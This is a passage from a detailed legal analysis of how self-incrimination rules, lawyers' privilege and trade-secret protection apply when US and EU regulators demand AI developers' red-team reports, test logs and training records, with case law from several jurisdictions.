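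Civil investigators can usually share evidence with prosecutors more easily than prosecutors can share it with them. The FTC can give other law-enforcement agencies material from a civil investigative demand if they promise to keep it confidential. Federal prosecutors generally need a court order to give grand jury material to government lawyers for a civil case. Florida's prosecutors issued the April subpoenas through their own office, so grand jury secrecy may not stop them from sharing what they obtain with the civil team.

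Altman is a defendant in the civil case, so opposing lawyers could question him under oath. Section 914.04 does not cover civil testimony, so prosecutors could use his answers against him. If he claims the privilege, a civil jury may hold his silence against him, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), and some courts let juries hold an executive's silence against the company too. He could ask the judge to postpone his testimony until the criminal investigation ends, but judges are more willing to do this once a prosecutor has filed charges.

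## Self-incrimination in European and Commonwealth law

American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, but companies under investigation in the European Union have a limited one. They must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if this helps prove they broke the law. They may refuse to give answers that would amount to admitting they broke it. The EU courts developed this rule in competition cases and have not yet applied it to the AI Act.

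### Documents, facts and admissions

The rule comes from *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The Commission suspected plastics producers of fixing prices and ordered Orkem, a French chemicals company, to detail, among other things, every step the producers had considered or taken to support their price initiatives. According to the case note *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Court of Justice treated this as an attempt to make Orkem admit to price-fixing, which the Commission had to prove itself.

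On the same day and for the same reasons, the Court of Justice (1989) annulled three questions to Solvay, a Belgian company. It found that neither the laws of the member states nor the European Convention on Human Rights gave companies a general right to withhold evidence against themselves. It based the limit on questioning on the rights of the defence, a general principle of EU law. It applied this principle to early inquiries too, because evidence gathered at that stage can decide a case.

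The difference between a fact and an admission is clearest in the Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001). The Commission believed that a German maker of steel tubes had attended price-fixing meetings of a group known as the Europe-Japan Club. It asked the company for:

- the dates and places of the meetings and the firms that took part;
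- the names and travel documents of the company's own representatives;
- copies of invitations, agendas, minutes and internal memos;
- a description of the purpose and decisions of any meeting for which it could find no documents.

The company refused to answer any of this. The court, now called the General Court, held that it had to comply with the first three requests but not the fourth. Since the Commission already suspected price-fixing, describing the purpose of a meeting could amount to a confession. The court also annulled a question about how some older agreements related to the club's decisions, because answering it would have required the company to assess those decisions.

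A later ruling by the same court went further and protected the notes and working papers of such meetings. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in *Commission of the European Communities v SGL Carbon AG* (2006). SGL, a German company that had joined a cartel in graphite electrodes, could not withhold an existing document on the ground that it was evidence against the company. It could only argue later that the document meant something else. The questions about the purpose and results of meetings went too far, but the Court said they made up only a fifth of the information requested.

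SGL had also given an incomplete and misleading answer to a question it did not have to answer, and the Court refused to reduce its fine for cooperation on that point. A company that wants to use the privilege should therefore say openly which question it is refusing to answer.

In a case about chip prices, Qualcomm objected that compiling data for the Commission meant creating new documents. The Court of Justice held that this alone did not violate the privilege against self-incrimination. The General Court had already found that a request to explain discrepancies between Qualcomm's internal messages and its earlier answers was factual.

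### The fuller silence of individuals

Italy's financial regulator, Consob, fined a man identified as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for repeatedly postponing a hearing and then declining to answer questions at it. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person under investigation for insider dealing may stay silent if the answers might establish liability for an offence with penalties of a criminal nature. The person may not refuse to attend the hearing or use delaying tactics.

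This right also covers questions of fact if the answers could support a prosecution or affect the penalty. A person in DB's position could therefore refuse to say who attended a meeting, although a company must answer. DB had not asked the judges to change the rule for companies, and they left it in place. They held that the company cases could not be applied by analogy to individuals, as eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings* reports.

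The ruling could help someone who develops a general-purpose model without forming a company, because a natural person can be a provider under the AI Act. It matters less for OpenAI's employees when they deal with the Commission, which cannot question them under Article 91, but they would need it if a national prosecutor questioned them.

In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, the Court of First Instance explained that German authorities could use what the company told the Commission to decide whether to open a national investigation, but not as evidence. To use the information as evidence, they had to ask for it again under their own powers. This limit came from the competition rules, and the AI Act has no equally explicit one.

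### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. The Convention does not mention a privilege against self-incrimination, but the Court inferred one from Article 6 in *Funke v. France* (1993). French customs officers had demanded a man's foreign bank statements, which they believed existed but could not find. The Court held that France had violated his rights by penalising him for not producing them.

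In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had to answer inspectors' questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his right to a fair trial. It held that the right not to incriminate oneself could protect even apparently harmless answers, but not material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples and documents that the police seize under a warrant.

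*Funke* and *Saunders* are hard to reconcile because bank statements exist independently of their owner's will. *Chambaz v. Switzerland* (2012) added to the difficulty. Switzerland had fined a taxpayer for refusing to supply all documents about his dealings with a company and its banks, and the Court found a violation without discussing whether the papers already existed.

The European Court of Human Rights' *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022) offers a way to reconcile them. Dutch tax officials had learned from stolen bank data that Levinus de Legé had an account in Luxembourg. A judge ordered him to produce the statements or pay €5,000 a day, up to €50,000. De Legé complied, and the officials used the statements to recalculate a tax fine. The Court asked three main questions:

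1. Did the authorities compel him, and was the information for use in criminal proceedings, including proceedings over a punitive fine?
2. If so, did they demand specific, relevant documents that already existed and that they knew about? The privilege does not cover such documents, but it can cover a "fishing expedition" for papers whose existence the authorities only suspect.
3. If the privilege does apply, did the compulsion destroy its essence? This depends on how severe the pressure was, what safeguards existed, and how the authorities used the evidence.

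De Legé lost at the second step. Escobar Veas (2023) compares this reasoning to the American "foregone conclusion" doctrine.

The European Court of Human Rights applied the distinction to digital evidence in *Minteh v. France* (2026). A drug suspect refused to reveal the passcodes to phones that the police had seized, and France convicted him for refusing. The Court rejected his complaint, reasoning that the police wanted the data, not the passcodes, and that the data existed independently of his will. The police might also have broken into the phones by technical means.

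Javier Escobar Veas criticises this in Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026). He argues that knowing a passcode is itself evidence that a suspect controls a phone, and that nobody had shown the police could have opened these phones without it. He would instead ask whether the authorities are making a suspect take an active part in building the case. Anna Pivaty argues for a similar test in *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones*, published by Fair Trials, a campaign group that intervened in the case. The Court is also careless with its precedents, wrongly listing *De Legé* among the cases in which it found a violation.

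Their criticism is strongest where an individual's memory is the only way to reach the evidence. That criticism would not help OpenAI much if the Commission wanted the research model that the company encrypted after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could give access without any individual confessing, and EU law already requires companies to cooperate actively.

It is uncertain how far companies can rely on the Strasbourg cases. The Strasbourg court has applied other fair-trial rights to companies but has never directly decided whether a company has the privilege against self-incrimination. In *SGL Carbon*, the Court of Justice acknowledged the newer Strasbourg rulings but still followed *Orkem*. *SGL Carbon* predates *Chambaz* and *De Legé*, so a developer could still argue that an order for "all documents on dangerous tests" is a fishing expedition. The developer would have a better chance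 with the ordinary objection that the Commission has not specified what it needs.

### Why the limit probably applies to the AI Act

European Commission requests under Article 91 carry no express protection against self-incrimination. The Commission's July Regulation doesn't add any, and it cites the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights only for a company's right to see its file. Van Cleynenbreugel (2023) points out that neither EU law nor the Convention expressly mentions the privilege. The lack of express protection is less significant than it looks, because the judges in *Orkem* inferred the privilege even though the competition regulation did not mention it.

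The Charter binds the Commission whenever it acts. Article 47 guarantees a fair hearing, and Article 48 protects the presumption of innocence and the rights of the defence. Under Article 52(3), a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right must have at least the same meaning and scope. Through this rule, the Strasbourg cases affect the Commission even though the EU is not a party to the Convention.

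A court would almost certainly apply at least the *Orkem* rule under the AI Act. The Commission could point out that the 2003 competition regulation has a recital stating the rule and the AI Act does not, but legislators cannot remove a fundamental right by leaving it out. The protection should start with the first request, even before formal proceedings open, because the Commission can fine a provider for not complying with that request.

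### Whether AI Act fines are criminal

If a fine counts as criminal, Article 6 of the Convention gives the company or person facing it stronger rights. To decide whether it does, the Strasbourg court considers how the law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe the penalty could be. The court has used these criteria since *Engel v. the Netherlands* (1976), and the EU courts have adopted them. The law's classification carries the least weight, since otherwise a legislature could avoid Article 6 by calling a punishment administrative.

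Article 101 of the AI Act does not describe its fines as criminal, but they must be dissuasive, and they punish intentional or negligent conduct without compensating anyone. They can also be severe, up to €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion.

AI Act fines probably count as criminal. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the Court treated a €6 million competition fine on a drug company as criminal. The best counterargument is that the Act's duties apply only to a small group of specialised businesses, and the Court often treats professional discipline as non-criminal. But any business that releases a general-purpose model must obey the Act, much as any business that sells goods must obey competition law.

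Whether AI Act fines are criminal would make less difference to a large developer than one might expect. The Court applies fair-trial rights less strictly outside the core of criminal law, and the European Court of Human Rights placed tax fines outside that core in *De Legé*. A company can rely on *Orkem* whether or not a fine is criminal, and a criminal fine would not give it the full right to silence in *DB*. The classification matters most to individual providers. If the fines are not criminal, an individual would have the full right only if the answers might later be used in a criminal prosecution.

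### Four demands to a developer

Suppose the Commission suspects that a large developer neglected its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and sends it four demands.

If the Commission requests an existing red-team report, the developer must hand it over, even if the report proves that staff knew of a dangerous fault. *SGL Carbon* established this rule for companies. A request that identifies a report the Commission already knows about would also satisfy *De Legé*.

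It is also settled that the Commission can demand a list of the people who approved a test, because such a list closely resembles the names it could demand in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*. If no list exists, the company must make one. The answer might ruin an employee's career, but the company cannot refuse on the employee's behalf. The Commission can safely ask "Who approved the July test?" because the question is factual. Its only risk is loaded wording, such as "Who decided to ignore the risks?", which assumes that somebody ignored them.

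It is much less clear whether the developer must explain why its risk assessment failed. The developer can argue that the question presupposes a failure and requires it to judge its own conduct. If the law requires an adequate assessment, explaining why it was inadequate is close to admitting a breach. The annulled question about the older agreements in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* had a similar defect.

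The Commission can reply that an assessment may fail without anyone breaking the law, because the AI Act does not require developers to foresee everything. The cause may also be a plain fact, such as a faulty network setting that let an agent reach the internet. If the company has already said publicly that its safeguards failed, the Commission could ask for documents to support that account, much as it asked Qualcomm for documents to support a claim about how Qualcomm set prices.

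The developer has the better argument against the question as worded. The Commission could get most of the same information by asking which risks the company considered, what information it had, which safeguards were active, and what it changed afterwards.

The last demand is an order to run a new test whose result may prove the breach. Article 91 may not allow this, because it covers "information" and nobody has the result yet. If it does, the Commission can argue that the model's behaviour, like alcohol in a driver's blood, exists regardless of what the company wants, since nobody there composes the model's answers. *Qualcomm* also shows that a company may have to produce something new.

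The developer can answer that *De Legé* excludes from the privilege against self-incrimination only documents that existed before the authorities demanded them. It can also argue that red-teaming, unlike giving a blood sample, takes skill. Red-teamers must devise attacks and decide whether the model's response is dangerous, so the company's experts would be doing the investigators' work. In the Qualcomm case, the General Court accepted that companies cannot be made to do the investigators' job, although it found that the Commission had not demanded this.

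A court would probably allow an order to run a fixed set of prompts and return the raw output, if Article 91 gives the Commission that power. An order to find out whether the model can attack a power grid would be harder to defend, because the developer would have to design tests whose results could be used against it. The Commission can avoid most of this dispute by running its own tests under Article 92.

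### Britain, Australia and Canada

English law lets companies claim the full privilege, but Parliament has made many exceptions. The Court of Appeal recognised this right in *Triplex v Lancegaye* (1939), a libel case. In *Rio Tinto Zinc v Westinghouse* (1978), the House of Lords let British mining companies withhold documents from an American lawsuit because the documents could have exposed them to competition fines from the European Commission. That argument would probably fail now that Britain has left the EU, because the privilege in civil cases covers only offences and penalties under UK law.

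The privilege against self-incrimination is now weaker for existing documents. In *C plc v P* (2007), the Court of Appeal refused to apply it to computer material that existed independently of the search order. A British court would therefore probably make an AI developer hand over an existing red-team report.

When Parliament removes the privilege, it often restricts how prosecutors can use compelled answers. For example, the Serious Fraud Office can require answers, but prosecutors generally cannot use them as evidence against the person who gave them. After *Saunders*, Parliament added similar restrictions to many older laws.

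A company that receives an order from the data-protection regulator keeps part of the privilege. It may withhold information that would expose it to prosecution for any offence other than those under the data-protection law itself and certain false-statement offences. This could help if chat logs revealed some other crime by the company, but it would not protect the company from the regulator's fines, which are not criminal convictions.

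Australia denies companies the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993), the authority was prosecuting an oil company over pollution from a refinery and wanted its records. The High Court held by four votes to three that a company could not withhold documents because they would incriminate it. The majority thought the privilege mainly protected human dignity and that companies had enough resources to defend themselves. In 1995 the federal parliament extended the rule to answers as well as documents in federal court proceedings.

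The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result on narrower grounds in *R v Amway* (1989). The government was suing Amway over customs violations and wanted to question an Amway officer before the trial. Under Canada's Charter of Rights, a person charged with an offence cannot be compelled to be a witness against themselves. The Court held that a company cannot be a witness, so Amway could not use this right to stop its officer from answering.

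In Canada, even individuals have limited protection against the use of records that a regulator requires them to keep. In *R v Fitzpatrick* (1995), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a fishing captain's catch logs to prove overfishing, because keeping the logs was a condition of working in a regulated industry. If Canada required AI developers to log their tests, prosecutors could make the same argument against a developer who works alone.

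## Lawyers' privilege and tests run under legal direction

American companies can refuse to hand over confidential communications with their lawyers. Unlike the privilege against self-incrimination, this protection covers companies as well as people, and the contents need not be incriminating. Some law firms therefore advise AI developers to run red-team exercises under a lawyer's direction. Doing so can keep the lawyer's advice about a test secret, but it is much less reliable for hiding what the model did.

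### The two American protections

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The Supreme Court applied it to companies' internal investigations in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). After Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a subsidiary might have bribed foreign officials, its general counsel sent managers a confidential questionnaire. The tax authorities later demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because more junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who answers a company lawyer's questions about a failed test. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can give the engineer's answers to prosecutors without the engineer's consent.

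Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The tax authorities could not ask what Upjohn's employees had told the lawyers, but they could ask the employees what had happened. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke write that investigators may likewise question staff about a model's weakness, even if the staff learned of it only from a privileged report. Emailing a test log to the legal department does not make the log privileged.

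The work-product rule covers documents that a company, its lawyers or its consultants prepare because they expect litigation. A vague awareness that AI companies get sued is not enough. The rule can protect a consultant's notes that no lawyer has read, but it is weaker than attorney-client privilege, since an opponent can get factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts almost never order disclosure of a lawyer's opinions and strategy.

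A company that claims either protection has to list what it is withholding. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General told OpenAI to give each withheld document's date, author, recipients and subject, and the basis for the claim. The state would learn when the lawyers became involved and who saw the results, even without reading the documents.

### Why law firms offer to direct the tests

Eichen and colleagues warn that red-team records are most dangerous to a company that cannot show it acted on the findings. They recommend that one team test the model's performance while another, working for an outside lawyer, looks for legal risks. The second team should come from a different contractor and share its results with as few people as possible. The retailer Target split its investigation of a data breach in this way, and a court upheld privilege over the lawyers' investigation.

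In *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center*, the law firm DLA Piper advertises "privileged, multidisciplinary testing", in which its lawyers try to get a client's chatbot to produce unlawful output.

A court would want to know why the client ordered the test, and the law firm's own marketing could weaken a claim of privilege. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) recommends testing throughout a product's design and promises better model behaviour, fewer embarrassing headlines and help in complying with the AI Act. These are good reasons to test, but most are business reasons.

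### How important the legal purpose must be

American courts disagree about when privilege protects documents that have both a legal and a business purpose. Kavanaugh (2014), in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc*, set out the test that favours companies most. Harry Barko had accused his former employer, a military contractor, of inflating costs and taking kickbacks in wartime Iraq, and he wanted the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that defence regulations required such investigations, so the company would have carried one out whether or not it wanted legal advice.

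The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling. It held that the privilege applied if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even if a regulation required the investigation. The privilege also covered the many interviews done by non-lawyers, because they were working for the company's legal department. The same court blocked a second disclosure order in 2015, and Barko eventually lost the lawsuit. A developer could use the first decision to argue that a test required by law was also a way of getting legal advice.

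OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where the federal appeals court applies a narrower test for privilege. *In re Grand Jury* (2021) involved a law firm that had advised a client on tax and also prepared tax returns. The court looked at the primary purpose of the communications and upheld orders holding the client's company and the firm in contempt for withholding papers. It left open whether privilege applies when legal advice is one of several primary purposes. The Supreme Court heard an appeal in January 2023 but dismissed it two weeks later without deciding the case.

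State investigations are further complicated because state courts have their own privilege rules. California courts look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, so the claim to privilege is stronger when a firm was hired to give legal advice than when it was hired mainly to test software.

The Capital One case shows how a report can fall outside work-product protection even when a lawyer ordered it. In July 2019 the bank discovered a breach affecting about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), the bank's outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant within days and had it report to them. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and the bank first paid for the work from a "business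 critical" budget. The report went to the board, regulators, an outside auditor and about 50 employees who were not lawyers.

In June 2020 a federal judge in Virginia upheld an order requiring Capital One to give the report on its data breach to customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged* reports that the bank did not have to produce materials "related" to the final report. Capital One later settled with its customers for $190 million.

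The bank had warned that companies would stop keeping experienced security firms on call if it meant losing protection. The judge replied that they could use a different firm, a different team or a different scope of work. Those options would be harder for an AI developer, because its own red team usually knows the model best.

Capital One lost its work-product claim, but the Iraq contractor won on attorney-client privilege, so a developer would normally claim both protections. However, attorney-client privilege covers an outside expert's report only if the lawyer needs the expert's help to give legal advice. A developer that red-teams every model before release, as its published safety policy promises, would have trouble with either claim.

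### One red-team project

Suppose a San Francisco developer wants to advertise that its new model refuses to help hackers. An outside lawyer, worried about a deception claim, hires a red team to check. The developer's own staff also run their usual hacking tests. The FTC is already investigating similar advertising, so litigation is a real prospect, and it later demands the records of both projects. A court would probably treat them roughly like this:

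| Record | Usual pre-release test | Test the lawyer ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's instructions | Privileged if they contain legal advice | Privileged |
| Raw model outputs | Open | Disputed |
| Scores | Open | The report may be privileged, but staff must answer questions about the results |
| Draft report | Open, except for legal comments | Probably privileged if few people saw it |
| Memo on liability | Privileged | Privileged |

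The raw outputs are the hardest to classify. A model is not a client, so its answers fit attorney-client privilege badly. The work-product rule fits better. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers for a group of authors had tested whether ChatGPT could summarise their clients' books, and OpenAI wanted all the results. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) reports that the court treated the prompts as opinion work product because they revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* explains that the plaintiffs could withhold the tests that had not supported their claims, but not those they had used in the complaint. A judge in the same district took a similar view in a music publishers' case against Anthropic.

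The developer could make this argument for prompts that its lawyer wrote. The argument would be much weaker if engineers had chosen the prompts, or if a program had generated thousands of them. The FTC would also have a better claim to the outputs than OpenAI had in *Tremblay*. OpenAI could put its own questions to ChatGPT, but the FTC cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, or on a version the developer has since changed. The FTC therefore has a strong case for substantial need, at least for outputs that do not reveal the lawyer's strategy.

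The scores are facts about the model, so an employee who knows that it helped with 14 of 100 attacks must say so under oath. Whether the draft report is protected depends more on how it was used. If the lawyer used it to write the liability memo, it is probably protected. If product managers used it to decide whether to release the model, the developer is in much the same position as Capital One.

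Staff can also create unprotected records by accident. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge refused to protect documents that a defendant had produced with an AI tool on his own initiative and later sent to his lawyers. A red-teamer would run a similar risk by asking a public chatbot to analyse the findings without instructions from the lawyer.

Legal direction therefore protects tests on a narrow question of liability fairly well, but protects routine safety testing poorly. It also makes the results less useful. Eichen and colleagues advise sharing them only with people who need them to deal with the legal risks, and telling regulators and the public as little as possible. The engineers who could fix the model may never read the report, and if they use it for ordinary engineering, the claim that the testing had a legal purpose weakens. A few American statutes protect particular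 kinds of self-testing even when no lawyer is involved, but none covers red-teaming in general.

### In-house lawyers in the European Union

The EU's privilege is narrower. The Court of Justice first recognised it in *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), although the competition regulation did not mention it. The communication must relate to the client's rights of defence, and the lawyer must be independent and qualified in Europe.

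In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court refused to extend this protection to in-house lawyers. Officials searching offices in Manchester had taken two emails between a manager and a lawyer employed by Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and had a formal guarantee of independence. The Court still thought that an employee was less able than an outside lawyer to resist commercial pressure from the company. It dismissed the appeal, and the Commission kept the emails. American federal courts do extend privilege to communications with in-house lawyers, and Kavanaugh treated those communications as fully eligible for it.

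American developers could also fail the other conditions. A memo from a San Francisco law firm is not privileged under *AM & S* if no lawyer qualified in Europe worked on it. The purpose test is also stricter. At an earlier stage of the Akzo case, the Court of First Instance held that a company's preparatory papers are privileged only if it wrote them exclusively to seek advice from an outside lawyer. Under that rule, the Commission could obtain a red-team report that engineers also use, even if a lawyer directed the test.

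These rules would probably carry over to the AI Act. The Court inferred the privilege from principles common to the member states, so the developer should have at least the *AM & S* protection. It could argue for more, because *Akzo* concerned only the Commission's competition investigations. It could also cite *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), a tax case in which the Court protected legal advice under the Charter's right to private communications, even when no dispute was expected. But that case concerned independent lawyers, so it supports protection only for advice from a developer's outside counsel. The concern that in-house lawyers are not independent of their employer applies to AI developers as much as to other companies.

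A provider could hardly justify withholding the red-teaming documentation that Article 55 requires just because a lawyer supervised the tests. For other documents, the provider would first decide for itself what to withhold, and would risk a fine if it got the law wrong.

### Advice that furthers a crime or fraud

Privilege does not apply when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or hide a crime or fraud. The most relevant recent case is about Meta's research on teenagers. The District of Columbia sued Meta under the District's consumer-protection law. Meta accidentally produced four documents in which researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them, then asked for the documents back.

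In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold four internal documents. Two relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of the research showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators might use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives. Meta was already facing related lawsuits when the lawyers gave this advice.

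Williams found only probable cause, which is well short of finding that Meta committed fraud. The District's version of the exception is also unusually broad because it covers other misconduct that is fundamentally inconsistent with a fair court process. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

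On 12 January 2026, however, a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Earlier that month, Williams had refused to reconsider the order. Meta then asked the District's highest court to intervene, but the court declined on 16 July. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying that it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out fraud. The order therefore stands, but the appeal judges did not say they would have made it themselves.

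Business groups supported Meta because they worried about the effect on routine legal advice. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a lawyers' association article called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell", and such advice is common. Their worry is reasonable, because Williams relied heavily on the lawyers' wish to limit Meta's liability, and limiting liability is an ordinary part of a lawyer's job. The ruling is more persuasive about removing findings from research to keep them from investigators.

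The safest legal advice for an AI developer is about accuracy, such as telling a red team to avoid exaggeration and to separate what it saw from what it suspects. Telling the team to delete the results of a failed test after a subpoena arrives would plainly be obstruction. Advice not to run the test at all falls between the two, and the Meta rulings leave its status unclear.

### Relying on a lawyer's advice as a defence

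A company can also lose the privilege by using legal advice in its own defence. It cannot tell a court that its lawyers approved a test and then refuse to show what they said.

OpenAI nearly lost its privilege this way in the New York copyright litigation. In 2018 an employee downloaded books from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted in 2022. In 2024 its lawyers told the writers suing it that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". When the writers asked for more information, OpenAI claimed that its reasons were privileged and tried to withdraw the statement.

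Magistrate Judge Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived the privilege. She thought the company had disclosed a privileged reason, kept changing its position, and put its good faith in issue by denying that it had wilfully infringed copyright.

Stein (2026) set that ruling aside on 6 February in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Saying that nobody was using the datasets revealed no legal advice, so it did not waive privilege. OpenAI's claims had been clumsy, and its lawyers had wrongly stopped a witness from answering a question about unprivileged facts, but Stein did not think this justified losing the privilege.

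Stein distinguished denying wilfulness from offering good faith as a defence. The authors have to prove wilfulness, which can raise damages to $150,000 a work, and OpenAI may dispute their evidence without revealing what its lawyers had told it. It would have to reveal that advice if it argued that it had honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and it promised not to make that argument. Stein also agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception did not apply, partly because OpenAI had recovered copies of the datasets and handed them over.

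The authors still had other ways to learn what OpenAI's leaders were thinking. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce parts of its president's journal and 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A developer under investigation for an unsafe test would face the same choice. If the Commission accused it of negligence under the AI Act, the developer might want to reply that outside lawyers had checked its risk assessment. But it would then struggle to keep their advice out of the case.

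### Sharing privileged material with a regulator

A developer might want to show a regulator its lawyers' full report on an incident to prove that it took the matter seriously. In most American courts, private plaintiffs could then demand the report too. A federal appeals court in St. Louis held in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978) that a company can waive privilege towards the government alone, which is called selective waiver, but few other courts have agreed.

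The federal appeals court covering California rejected selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though prosecutors had promised to keep the documents confidential. The prosecutors had obtained the documents with a subpoena, but the court called the disclosure voluntary because the recipient had asked for the subpoena and then complied without claiming privilege. A developer that receives a compulsory demand should therefore object to producing the privileged parts before it hands anything over. The federal appeals court covering New York also generally rejects selective waiver, but has left room for an exception when the authority signs a confidentiality agreement.

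Under the federal evidence rules, giving an agency one privileged report waives privilege over other papers on the same subject only if the disclosure was intentional and fairness requires reading them together. Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because it is waived only if the company shows the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on to one. An evaluator such as METR would not usually count as an opponent, but an agency investigating the company usually would.

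A developer can avoid much of the risk of waiving privilege by giving the regulator logs, scores and a factual account, and leaving out the lawyers' analysis. A federal statute lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without waiving the privilege towards anyone else, but AI developers have no equivalent protection when they report to the FTC or a state attorney general.

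## Trade secrets and confidentiality

A developer that cannot claim legal privilege over a training log may still object that rivals would benefit from reading it. In the United States and the European Union, a company can rarely withhold a record from a regulator on this ground. The objection mainly affects who else may read the record once the regulator has it.

### What counts as a trade secret

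The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects business and technical information if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also gain economic value from the fact that people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily find it out. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has much the same test. It protects information if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not already know it, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

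The weights of a closed model easily meet both definitions, since anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. Once a developer publishes the weights, they are no longer secret, although the training method may still be secret.

A data mixture is the proportions of web pages, computer code, books and other material in a model's training data. The sources may all be public, but the proportions can still be a trade secret if rivals do not know them. Training logs usually qualify too, because they record which settings worked. American law also protects knowledge of what failed, which could help a rival avoid the same mistakes.

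Test methods can be trade secrets if the developer has not published them. Unpublished test questions are especially valuable because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

A bad test result fits the American definition less well. The developer may lose customers if they learn that its model helps hackers, but information qualifies only if somebody else could profit from it. A detailed account of how the fault arose in training would probably qualify, because it might help a rival avoid the same fault, but the bare fact that a safeguard failed in 40 of 100 attempts probably would not. A European developer has a slightly better argument, because under the Directive's preamble information is commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business interests. However, the Directive protects people who reveal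 misconduct in the public interest.

A red-team report can be partly secret. The developer could reasonably ask a regulator to keep the attack prompts and training details confidential, but would find it harder to justify secrecy for the finding that the attacks worked.

### Why secrecy rarely defeats a demand

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege. Judges usually protect them by restricting who may see them. If the FTC demands Anthropic's training logs, Anthropic can mark them confidential but generally has to produce them. The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it collects, but it can give the logs to Congress and use them in a lawsuit.

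The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the authorities. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act apply the Act's confidentiality rules to the documentation they require, "including trade secrets". This wording implies that developers must hand over the documentation even if it contains trade secrets.

A developer's bad test results are most likely to become public during a lawsuit. In federal courts in California, a party normally has to show compelling reasons to seal documents attached to an important motion. Protecting a trade secret is usually a good enough reason, but avoiding embarrassment is not. A test result that stayed confidential throughout an investigation could therefore become public when the government sues.

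### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental tests of its pesticides, and had to give the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get permission to sell the pesticides. The company objected when the EPA gained the power to publish the results and use them in considering rivals' applications. Like an AI developer's internal evaluations, the results came from a company testing its own products.

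The Court held that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that Monsanto's rights depended on what the law had promised when it submitted each set of data:

- **Before 22 October 1972**, no law guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto could not reasonably expect it, so disclosure or use of this data took nothing from the company.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, companies could designate data as trade secrets, and the law explicitly guaranteed that the agency would protect them. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking.
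- **From 1 October 1978**, the law told applicants how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto submitted data on those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides, so there was no taking.

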